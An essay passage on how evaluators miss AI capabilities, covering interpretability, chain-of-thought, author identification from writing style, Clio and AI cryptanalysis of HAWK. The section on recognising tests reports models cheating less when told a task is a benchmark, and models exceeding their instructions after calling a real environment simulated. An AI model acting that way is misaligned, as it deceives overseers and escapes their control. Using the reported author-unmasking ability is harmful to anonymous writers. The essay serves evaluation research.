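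Later researchers tested related methods on tasks whose skills they knew. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (2023) tracked a model's performance on each example of an artificial task at 120 points in each of ten training runs. Grouping examples with similar performance histories recovered the right skill 61.0% of the time. The best alternative, grouping examples by the trained model's internal representation of them, did so 38.4% of the time.

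*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) examined the arithmetic case with a small model learning three-digit addition. Grouping answers by how their error fell during training separated the digits of the sum but did not isolate carrying, since at most 51% of the answers in any group involved a carry. The paper's method, POLCA, divides the changes in error among directions in parameter space before grouping the answers. It chooses these directions from those along which the error curves most sharply. This can separate improvements that cancel or blur together in the total, and carrying then formed groups of its own.

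POLCA is a real advance because it drops the assumption that each prediction depends on only one skill. But carrying digits in addition is a very familiar skill, and the researchers could recognise the right groups because they had labelled every sum in advance. With ordinary text, they would get groups of related examples, and someone would have to work out what the examples in each group had in common.

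### Words for what has no name

An automatic labeller, like the people who named factors, describes even a strange feature using ideas people already have. Schut and colleagues had the same difficulty describing AlphaZero's concepts. Their best description of one was roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and they warned that any description in ordinary language would make a new idea resemble old ones.

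In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts, much as Griffin coined "echolocation". One of their examples is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the sentiment neuron, because its activity matched whether a text was positive or negative. The familiar name encourages people to assume that the network's concept of sentiment is the same as theirs. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, reminds them that the two may differ.

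Hewitt and colleagues partly agree that a long enough description in ordinary English could express any concept. But they point out that people could hardly talk about buildings if they had to describe a house every time, and that short words combine into new ones, such as "houseboat". They also argue that a model with superhuman abilities should have more concepts that people lack, and AlphaZero supports this over the opposing view that models will come to share human concepts as they improve.

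They also offer a way to teach a model such a word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary, put it into requests such as "give me a ___ answer", and train its embedding, the numbers that represent it, until the model's responses resemble the training examples. Because they train only the embedding, the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

In one early trial, researchers trained a word on pairs of answers that Google's Gemma model had itself rated high and low, so that the word would mean what Gemma considered a good answer. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced ones it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. Some of the "extremely not" good answers were refusals, which Gemma often rated lowest. The difference was small, but it did reveal something about the model's standards.

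*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) later reported a fuller test. The team trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, and then asked the model what each word meant. To check each explanation, they substituted it for the word in the request and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

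On average, the new words moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its default to the training examples. Single-word synonyms moved it 25% of the way, and explanations that a second model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire moved it 83%. But an explanation could do much worse than the word it described. One word that made the model use "like" more often worked fully, while its explanation moved the behaviour only 32% of the way.

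The model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different Google model's responses also became much shorter. Both models evidently associated "lack" with brevity, which people would not expect. An English label can therefore be accurate for a model and still mislead people who read it.

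These tests show that a new word can represent a concept, but people had chosen nearly all the concepts. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable. People have no ordinary term for that quality and would struggle to recognise it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with examples in the request instead.

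Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that new words controlled a model better than a common form of further training with the same data and settings. The model occasionally explained a new word by making up another one, which doesn't help a human reader. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained words for traits that developers worry about and used them to shape a model's later training. Both works start from a trait someone has already chosen. To use the technique for discovery, an evaluator could train a word on a group of examples that a clustering program had found but nobody could explain, then ask the model about the word.

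### From representation to ability

Even a well-understood feature shows only that a model represents something, and the model may be unable to act on it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between what a model represented and what its answers showed. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom were in danger. The model's answers identified 65 of the 144 (45%). The team also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. Given one dangerous case and one harmless case, the probe ranked the dangerous one higher 98.2% of the time.

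These two percentages measure different things. The model's 45% depends on how readily it raises the alarm, and a model that did so more readily would catch more of the dangers but also raise more false alarms. The probe's 98.2% doesn't depend on a threshold. The probe may also have had an easier task, because physicians had written 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that recognised only who wrote the text would score about 83%. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the two percentages suggest, though the probe still scored well above 83%.

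Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model use the information it represented. A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with danger, but forcing the 20 strongest to high values changed none of the model's verdicts. This is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. The team had trained theirs on only the 400 cases, and about 9% of its features were active on a typical word, a high share for a sparse autoencoder. Forcing random features to high values also changed nothing, so the intervention may have been too weak.

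Pushing the activations towards those from cases the model had caught worked better. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed dangers but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections, raising the total from 65 to 80. Detecting 80 of 144 dangers is still too unreliable to count as a capability. Other prompts or further training might bring out more detections, but the probe's success does not show that they would.

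Games allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can calculate the payoff from acting optimally on a given belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extracts a model's estimate of the situation from its activations, works out the best move given that estimate, and compares that move's payoff with what the model earned. The models earned less than their estimates would have allowed. The same gap appeared when the comparison used estimates the models stated in words, so errors in reading the activations can't fully explain it.

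Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and miss an ability, because a model may have it without representing the concepts people associate with it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy was only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength. An evaluator who searched those deeper layers for familiar concepts might conclude that the network played poorly.

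Features should therefore be treated as signs of a possible ability, which a test of behaviour must then confirm. Schut and colleagues used such a test when they required a student network to play better after training on a concept's positions. To adapt it to language, an evaluator could collect texts that activate an unexplained feature and train a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to half of them. The feature would mark something learnable if the weaker model then matched the stronger one more often on the other half, and gained less from training on random texts. The evaluator would still need an independent way to check the answers, since the weaker model could just as well have learned the stronger one's mistakes.

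## Capabilities first noticed by people reading outputs

Few people can examine the internals of a commercial model, but anyone who uses one can read its outputs. Readers noticed three abilities this way before evaluators had tests for them: reasoning step by step, naming the author of an unsigned text, and recognising that a situation is a test.

### Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper introducing GPT-3 reported that the model was bad at multiplication. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, early users found a way to get correct answers in July 2020. Some of them were playing AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. The model usually got a problem wrong when they asked only for the answer, but it could get it right when they wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

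In Branwen's simplified explanation, a model that gets each step right with probability P solves an n-step problem with probability Pⁿ. For five steps, that is 59% if P is 90% and 95% if P is 99%. GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text in its context window, so writing a step down makes the next one easier. Most human writing leaves out the intermediate steps, and GPT-3 did too unless the prompt led it to include them.

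Users were already asking language models to show their working, as mathematics teachers ask pupils to do, but nobody had measured the effect. Enthusiasts discussed the technique widely, and several research groups later rediscovered it. In January 2022 researchers at Google measured its effect and named it chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few solved problems before the question and included the working, for example "12 × 7 = 84 jars, and 84 − 5 = 79" instead of just "79". In May another team found that adding "Let's think step by step", without any solved problems, was enough for a large gain.

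The published figures come from several models. PaLM was a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Text-davinci-002 was a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, and davinci was the original from 2020. MultiArith is a set of arithmetic word problems, mostly easier than those in GSM8K.

| Model | Test | Prompt | Answer only | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | GSM8K | Solved problems | 17.9% | about 58% |
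| Text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Solved problems | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | Added phrase | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | Added phrase | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Davinci | MultiArith | Added phrase | 3.3% | 19.0% |
| Davinci | MultiArith | Solved problems | 8.1% | 44.3% |

These comparisons are good confirmation because each pair of figures comes from the same model and problems, with only the prompt changed. The last two rows matter most for the history because they show that the ability was already present in the model people had been using since 2020 and did not come from later tuning.

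Model size also mattered. Google's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022) reports that the method starts to work at around 100 billion parameters. Anyone who had tried it on a smaller model would probably have concluded that it was useless.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the researcher Andy Matuschak points out that 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper, and suggests that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release. The history supports a weaker conclusion. OpenAI had tested arithmetic before release but failed to elicit what the model could do, much like the testers who showed a model chess positions as grids of letters. Users found a better prompt within weeks, and a patient tester might have found it too. Most of the 19 months passed after that discovery, while few researchers took a technique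 from a fantasy game seriously enough to measure it.

### Naming the author of an unsigned text

The earlier example of an ability no test would call for, working out who wrote an anonymous complaint, was invented, but real models can do something very similar. The first reports came from people using the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but had not yet tuned into an assistant. When Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing aid, it repeatedly attributed the text to him. A Haskell programmer gave it two paragraphs of a draft blog post, and it soon produced a link to her drafts with her name in it.

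A pseudonymous researcher called janus then measured the effect by putting the words "comment by" after a 300-word comment and reading off the probability of each possible next word. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the base model identified Branwen as the author with 92% confidence. This was an easy case, because Branwen had posted more than 11,000 comments on the same forum.

A second comment, by METR's founder Beth Barnes, was more informative. The model gave her only about a 6% chance of having written it, but that was roughly 1,100 times the chance it gave her of having written someone else's comment in the same discussion. For a weaker model the ratio was only about 4, and the probabilities were so tiny that it would almost never have named her. Probabilities can therefore reveal an ability before it shows up in a model's answers, although two comments are very little evidence.

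People who worked with base models used the name truesight for one ability they noticed. *Truesight* describes it as a model's ability to tell a reader things about an author that the text does not state, and attributes it to learning by predicting the next word. An economist and a schoolchild continue the same sentence differently, so a model that can tell who is writing will predict better. Evaluators had little chance of noticing this ability because they mostly gave fixed tasks to tuned assistants, which tend to avoid bold guesses about strangers.

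The journalist Kelsey Piper brought wider attention to AI's ability to identify a writer from a sample of their text in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026. She gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television comedy, and it named her as the author. ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed another columnist. Claude also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and her college application essay from 15 years earlier.

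As precautions, Piper used a mode without memory, had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and tried it through the API. Claude failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, but it sometimes guessed other members of the same circle, perhaps because friends pick up each other's writing habits.

Others soon repeated the experiment. A blogger who called himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet got the same result and described his method in *Claude knows who you are* (2026). Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reported that its writer Tom Chivers had succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book. His result is weaker evidence because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

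Reports like these also have a selection problem, since people are more likely to write about correct guesses than wrong ones. One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude had learned that she often plays this game with new models, which would make her a good guess whenever someone asks. Another reader found that a model kept naming writers he had listed in his own settings. When he deleted the list and tried again, it named Piper.

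### A controlled test of author identification

Earlier experiments gave models a set of candidate texts and asked which one had the same author as a new text. Models did much better than chance, but choosing from a list is far easier than Piper's task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no list to choose from, no web access and no samples of anyone's writing.

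Their largest set contained 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the names of the 3,342 reviewers had ever been public, so no model could have memorised who wrote which review. One team member, who had helped run the conference, carried out this part of the study himself and did not share the reviews with the others.

| Model | Reviews with the right name |
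|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 37.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% |

The average reviewer wrote between four and five of these reviews, so a model that always named the same reviewer would typically be right 0.03% of the time. Neither Piper's fame nor a habit of guessing a few well-known writers can explain this result. When the team gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The list omitted some reviewers, so it could have scored at most 84%.

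The study also shows that "identifying authors" is too broad a description of this capability, because models recognise people whose writing they have probably seen a lot of. Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of new comments on Reddit, a discussion site. The figure was 69% for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year and 2% for people who had not posted there. The team also asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each ICML reviewer, given only the name. It identified 76% of reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated least familiar.

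It is harder to tell whether the models recognise style or subject matter. Desai and colleagues tried changing each, much as Harding and Sharadin recommend. For each of 34 recent papers on language processing, they gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the topic. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when it had the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the main text and had to say who wrote it. Knowing the field therefore explains much of the success with papers. The last increase may not come from style either, because authors tend to cite themselves.

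Style seems to matter more in reviews. When the team had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite 398 private reviews to disguise the writer while keeping the meaning, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon at identifying reviewers fell from about 41% to about 15%. Both still did far better than chance, so rewriting offers only partial protection.

The models' own explanations can't establish how they reached their guesses. Piper thought some of them were nonsense that the model made up afterwards. Desai and colleagues found that outside sources supported 95.9% of 5,414 checkable claims in the explanations of four models. But a model can cite a true fact about an author, such as where she works, to justify a guess it reached in some other way.

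The software used to access the model also affected the result. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the ordinary API. An evaluator who had tried only Claude Code would have underestimated the risk.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether models can tell human from AI writing. In May 2026, someone accused the eventual winner of a short-story prize of using AI. Granta, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether this was true. Many people mocked the magazine as naive because they believed models were poor at this, as earlier research had indeed found. By the autumn, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as the specialised detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

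### Recognising a test

In March 2024 an Anthropic employee described an odd answer that Claude 3 Opus gave in one of the company's retrieval tests, in which testers hide one sentence in a long collection of documents and ask a question about it. The hidden sentence was about pizza toppings, and the documents were about subjects such as programming languages and startups. Claude found the sentence and added that someone might have put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention.

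The remark hinted that the model could recognise tests. But a sentence about figs and goat cheese is plainly out of place among essays on software, and a model might make the same comment about any strange document. To show that a model recognises tests, an evaluator has to compare its judgments of tests with its judgments of ordinary use.

Researchers already used the broader term situational awareness for a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. By 2025 they were using a narrower term, evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines this as a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, whether or not it says so.

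Needham and colleagues built the first benchmark for models' ability to tell tests from real use in 2025. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so random guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

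Later models comment on tests much more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which new models continued old internal programming tasks while another model imitated the software they used. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models doing real work.

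The evaluation organisation Apollo Research found much higher rates in scenarios designed to tempt models into deception or sabotage. At the same reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

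These percentages partly measure a model's propensity to call something a test. A model that called everything a test would reach 100% in Apollo's scenarios and score 0.5 on Needham's benchmark. OpenAI also tracks the related habit of reasoning about how work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. This reasoning was almost equally common in real traffic and in the simulation. OpenAI takes the match as a sign that the simulation is realistic, but it also suggests that a model can reason about graders without having recognised a test.

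There is better evidence that Astra can recognise some tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute put it in simulated security exercises, Astra sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. But an unreliable ability to recognise tests may be more dangerous than none. In earlier incidents described by the institute, models from other companies wrongly said that parts of a real environment were simulated and then took actions beyond their instructions.

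Counting remarks about being tested also misses cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to look for this recognition in the model's internal activity. cheema reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the investigator's evidence linked awareness of a test to something the model did, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate the size or direction of the effect.

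*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a programming task that invites cheating. When the tester added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it covers only one task. A model that recognises tests may behave differently in them, and OpenAI says this has already happened in alignment evaluations. Failing to see a behaviour in testing is therefore weaker evidence that such a model is incapable of it.

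### Clio, a method for reading at scale

All three discoveries depended on somebody happening to read the right output and thinking it worth mentioning. Nobody can read millions of conversations, and users would not want a company's staff reading theirs. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system in which models read the conversations and staff see only groups of them.

Suppose a user pastes in an unsigned book review and asks Claude who wrote it. Clio first has a model summarise the conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other identifying details. The summary might be "The user wanted to find out who wrote a review." An embedding model then places the summary close to others like it.

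A clustering algorithm called k-means divides the summaries into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats both steps until little changes. Another model reads a sample from each group, along with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a label for what sets the group apart, such as "Identify the author of a text". Clio can also combine these groups into broader ones, so staff can start from a general topic and work down to narrower ones.

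Clio protects privacy by removing identifying details from the summaries and discarding any group that comes from too few users. A model also checks the finished labels for private information before anyone sees them.

To test Clio, Anthropic generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations in several languages, on topics it chose beforehand. Clio recovered the right topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can sort conversations and describe the result. But the test included only topics Anthropic had chosen, so it doesn't measure how often Clio would detect something nobody expected.

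### A new use or a new ability?

Anthropic has used Clio to look for unexpected patterns in conversations with Claude, including after releasing new features. Among a million conversations, it found groups of people who wanted help interpreting dreams, solving crosswords or preparing for disasters. It also found a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, which was apparent only when their conversations were viewed together because each one looked harmless. These findings showed how people were using Claude but did not reveal new abilities.

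The three earlier discoveries show why clustering by topic tends to find uses rather than capabilities. Clio would probably have filed GPT-3's arithmetic dialogues under fantasy role-play, because the players were role-playing. It would have summarised the retrieval test as a question about pizza. It would have put the request to identify a reviewer in a suitable group, but the label would have been the same whether Claude always named the right person or never did, so Clio would have shown only that people wanted this ability.

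A growing group of similar requests can still be a useful clue. People stop asking for things a model does badly, so a sudden rise in requests to identify authors after a new release would suggest that the model had started to succeed at this. But requests could also rise because they are in fashion. Clio found a group of people asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question that had become popular because models got it wrong.

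Clio would be better suited to finding abilities if its summaries covered more than the topic of each conversation. The system can extract other attributes, so an evaluator could have it record what the model said that the user had not requested, or what seemed to surprise the user. The remark about being tested and the suggestions of memory checks in the clinic's phone summaries would then stand out. Someone would still need to work out what the ability is and test it on new cases, but they would be reading a few hundred unusual groups instead of a million conversations.

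The privacy threshold would still be an obstacle. If Clio discarded groups with fewer than 50 users, for example, staff would never see a strange ability that had appeared in conversations with 20 people. Lowering the threshold would expose those people to more scrutiny. The company could instead run the same analysis without a threshold on conversations from volunteers or its own staff, who can agree to closer reading.

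### What it costs to find out after release

Reading users' conversations can reveal an ability only after users have access to it. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, on this problem. OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could build websites in JavaScript. Amodei said a company discovers some of what a model can do only after giving it to a million people, and he worried that he might make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

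The delay in noticing step-by-step reasoning did little harm. Users got better answers, and companies later trained models to reason at length before answering. If the ability had been dangerous, the same delay would have given people a year and a half to exploit it before most researchers noticed. The first person to find a harmful use also has less reason to tell anyone than a player who has taught a game character to multiply.

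Author identification falls between these cases, and much of the harm is to people who may never have used the model. The ICML reviewers wrote in 2020, when they had good reason to expect that nobody could recognise them from their prose, and they cannot take those reviews back. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting one's writing from the internet doesn't remove it from models that have already learned from it. The ability can also be used for impersonation. Opus 5.5 wrote comments in the style of Reddit users, given only their usernames and the name of a forum. For 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had identified from real comments, it later attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user it had imitated.

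A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond by training it to refuse or by blocking certain requests. The companies had hardly begun to do this, since even the Claude models, which refused most often, did so for fewer than 2% of the texts. If a company has published a model's parameters, users can keep running their copies regardless of what the company decides later. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the only model with published parameters that the team asked to name human authors. It was the worst at the task, but its successors may do better.

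Some of the reading can happen before release. In one promising example, OpenAI simulated programming work by taking 54,218 past tasks, keeping each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and having the new model write what came next. A monitor then checked for misbehaviour and flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. To test the simulation's realism, OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record from pairs containing one real and one simulated record. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing.

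The method has two weaknesses for finding unnamed capabilities. The monitor sorts what it finds into 11 kinds of misbehaviour chosen in advance, so it would not flag an ability that is merely strange. And the requests are ones that staff made to earlier models. People adapt their requests to what they think a model can do, so few would have asked an older model to say who wrote a code review.

The first weakness is easier to repair. Since both models continue the same conversations, an evaluator could have a third model describe how each pair of continuations differs, then group those descriptions the way Clio groups summaries. If the new model kept mentioning who wrote the code, even when nobody had asked it to, those descriptions would form a cluster that the evaluator could see before release. To address the second weakness, a developer could first give the model to a few thousand closely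 monitored users and invite them to try things that had always failed before. They would probably still miss behaviour that appears only once in millions of conversations.

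## Codebreaking by frontier models

Before releasing a model, a developer can also give it a hard problem that has no known answer. In 2026 Anthropic did this with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. Until recently, a small community of human experts did nearly all cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in cryptography. Skill at cryptanalysis is dangerous because a flaw in one algorithm affects every system that uses it, and replacing an algorithm can take years.

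### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message is authentic. Its designers intended it to resist attacks by quantum computers, because a powerful enough one, if built, could break most of today's signature schemes. The US standards agency NIST asked for new schemes in 2022. HAWK passed two rounds of expert review over two years and in May 2026 became one of nine candidates in the third round.

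Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for about $100,000. The one researcher supervising the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in HAWK's branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

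The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-sized versions remain impractical to attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimate for HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸. But larger keys would have removed HAWK's main attraction, its efficiency. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after the announcement, although Anthropic had shown them the attack in June.

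The HAWK-256 result was easy to confirm. Anthropic's program recovers a working key and signs a message with it, and NIST's software accepts the signature. A second result was much harder to check. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack is still far too slow to test by running it. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

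### The December discoveries

The next discoveries concerned algorithms in everyday use, unlike HAWK, which nobody had deployed. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their tests of unreleased models had separately turned up mathematical flaws in some of the algorithms that internet security relies on. NIST's new post-quantum standards do not have these flaws. The companies told the US government and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also now plan to adopt the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

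A few days earlier, on 2 December, three US agencies had announced that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. The National Security Agency, one of the three agencies, urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in current use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He would not name the algorithms.

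By December the companies already had a name for this ability and were testing for it. They said in their statement that they test cryptographic capabilities before release to learn what their models can do and to give defenders time. Because of the secrecy around the new results, outsiders cannot judge how far they go beyond the attack on HAWK, so that attack is the better case for asking what evaluators had expected and why.

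### What earlier tests measured

Most early tests asked models to decode messages. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which models such as GPT-4 unscrambled 77% of simple ciphers. The paper's own test ranged from the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, to the modern algorithms RSA and AES. *CipherBank*, another decoding test, showed significant gaps in models' performance on classical and custom ciphers.

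These tests are poor measures of cryptanalysis, and there were almost none of intermediate difficulty. The Caesar cipher is far too easy, and failing to decode an AES message reveals little about a model because no human expert can do it without the key either.

Other benchmarks, such as Cybench, used puzzles from security competitions, in which the organisers plant a weakness for contestants to find. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, its April 2026 report on testing the model, says the model solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles it was given in each of ten trials. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough. The card's other security tests mainly involved flaws in software and attacks on simulated networks. None of the tests it describes required a new attack on the design of a real cipher. Outside partners also did "open-ended testing, at their discretion,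 of cyber capabilities", but the findings the card reports from that testing concern networks and attempts to escape from a restricted computer.

A suitable benchmark appeared on 20 July, after HAWK's designers had already seen the attack. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) contains 191 algorithms, mostly from NIST's public competitions since 1997. People had already found practical attacks on 49. The other 142 had no known attack or, with a few exceptions, only attacks too slow to run. The team tested these at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. A model has to submit a program that carries out its attack, and the benchmark runs it against fresh secrets, so no person or judge model has to assess the answer.

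| Algorithms broken | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known practical attack | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| Weakened: easy | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| Weakened: medium | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% |
| Weakened: hard | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% |

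Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 algorithms at full strength (bottom row), but only two of those had a flaw in their design. Two had incomplete specifications, and the other ten had bugs in the code their designers supplied. Both design flaws were new to the researchers, and two models found one of them independently. Some successes on weakened versions are also misleading, because the weakening occasionally introduced a fault.

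### A new kind of ability or a higher level?

Anthropic's account partly supports the view that this was a new kind of ability. Claude had previously found mistakes in how programmers implemented cryptography, and now it found flaws in the mathematics. These tasks need different knowledge, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other. Anthropic also writes that a year earlier models could not break even the most basic ciphers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 77% from 2023, unless it excludes the simple codes in that study.

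HAWK's designers gave evidence for the opposite view. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Leo Ducas says that three or four earlier attacks by other researchers had come very close. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one line of attack, thought in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. Later that week, a human researcher reached similar results.

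The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen likewise notes that HAWK's team already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. Saarinen (2026) recounts in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that a rival team had proposed a different attack in June. He spent two days testing it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found that one of its assumptions did not hold. Cong Ling, a member of that team, wrote afterwards that AI had outpaced them and that "humans are slower than AI".

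The surprise was therefore how skilled the models were at codebreaking. Cryptanalysis is an old field with its own concepts and experts, and evaluators had already tested models on its easier forms. An ability can escape notice in four ways, and this case is the one where evaluators know of the ability but underestimate it, as the tax office did.

Fluri and colleagues' results also fit this reading. The weaker models usually identified the same weaknesses as Mythos 5 but ran out of time before they had a working attack. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of finishing a long task. By Branwen's formula for step-by-step reasoning, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. An evaluator who recorded only finished attacks could easily mistake that improvement for a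 new ability.

The AES result also involved a failure of elicitation. At first Mythos Preview did not seriously attempt the problem, and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". After its supervisor told it that models tend not to try because they treat the task as impossible, it rewrote its own instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it tried to switch to easier attacks or another cipher, and the supervisor had to send it back to the original problem. A standard single-prompt test would probably have recorded a failure.

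### What could have given earlier warning

A benchmark with graded difficulty would have helped most. Someone could have built a test like CryptanalysisBench in 2025, because its algorithms had been public for years and cryptographers routinely study weakened ciphers to measure progress. Mythos 5 broke 2.5 times as many algorithms as GLM-5.2 on the easy versions, but the two were only 4.5 percentage points apart at full strength. Improvement should show up on weakened ciphers well before a model threatens a real one.

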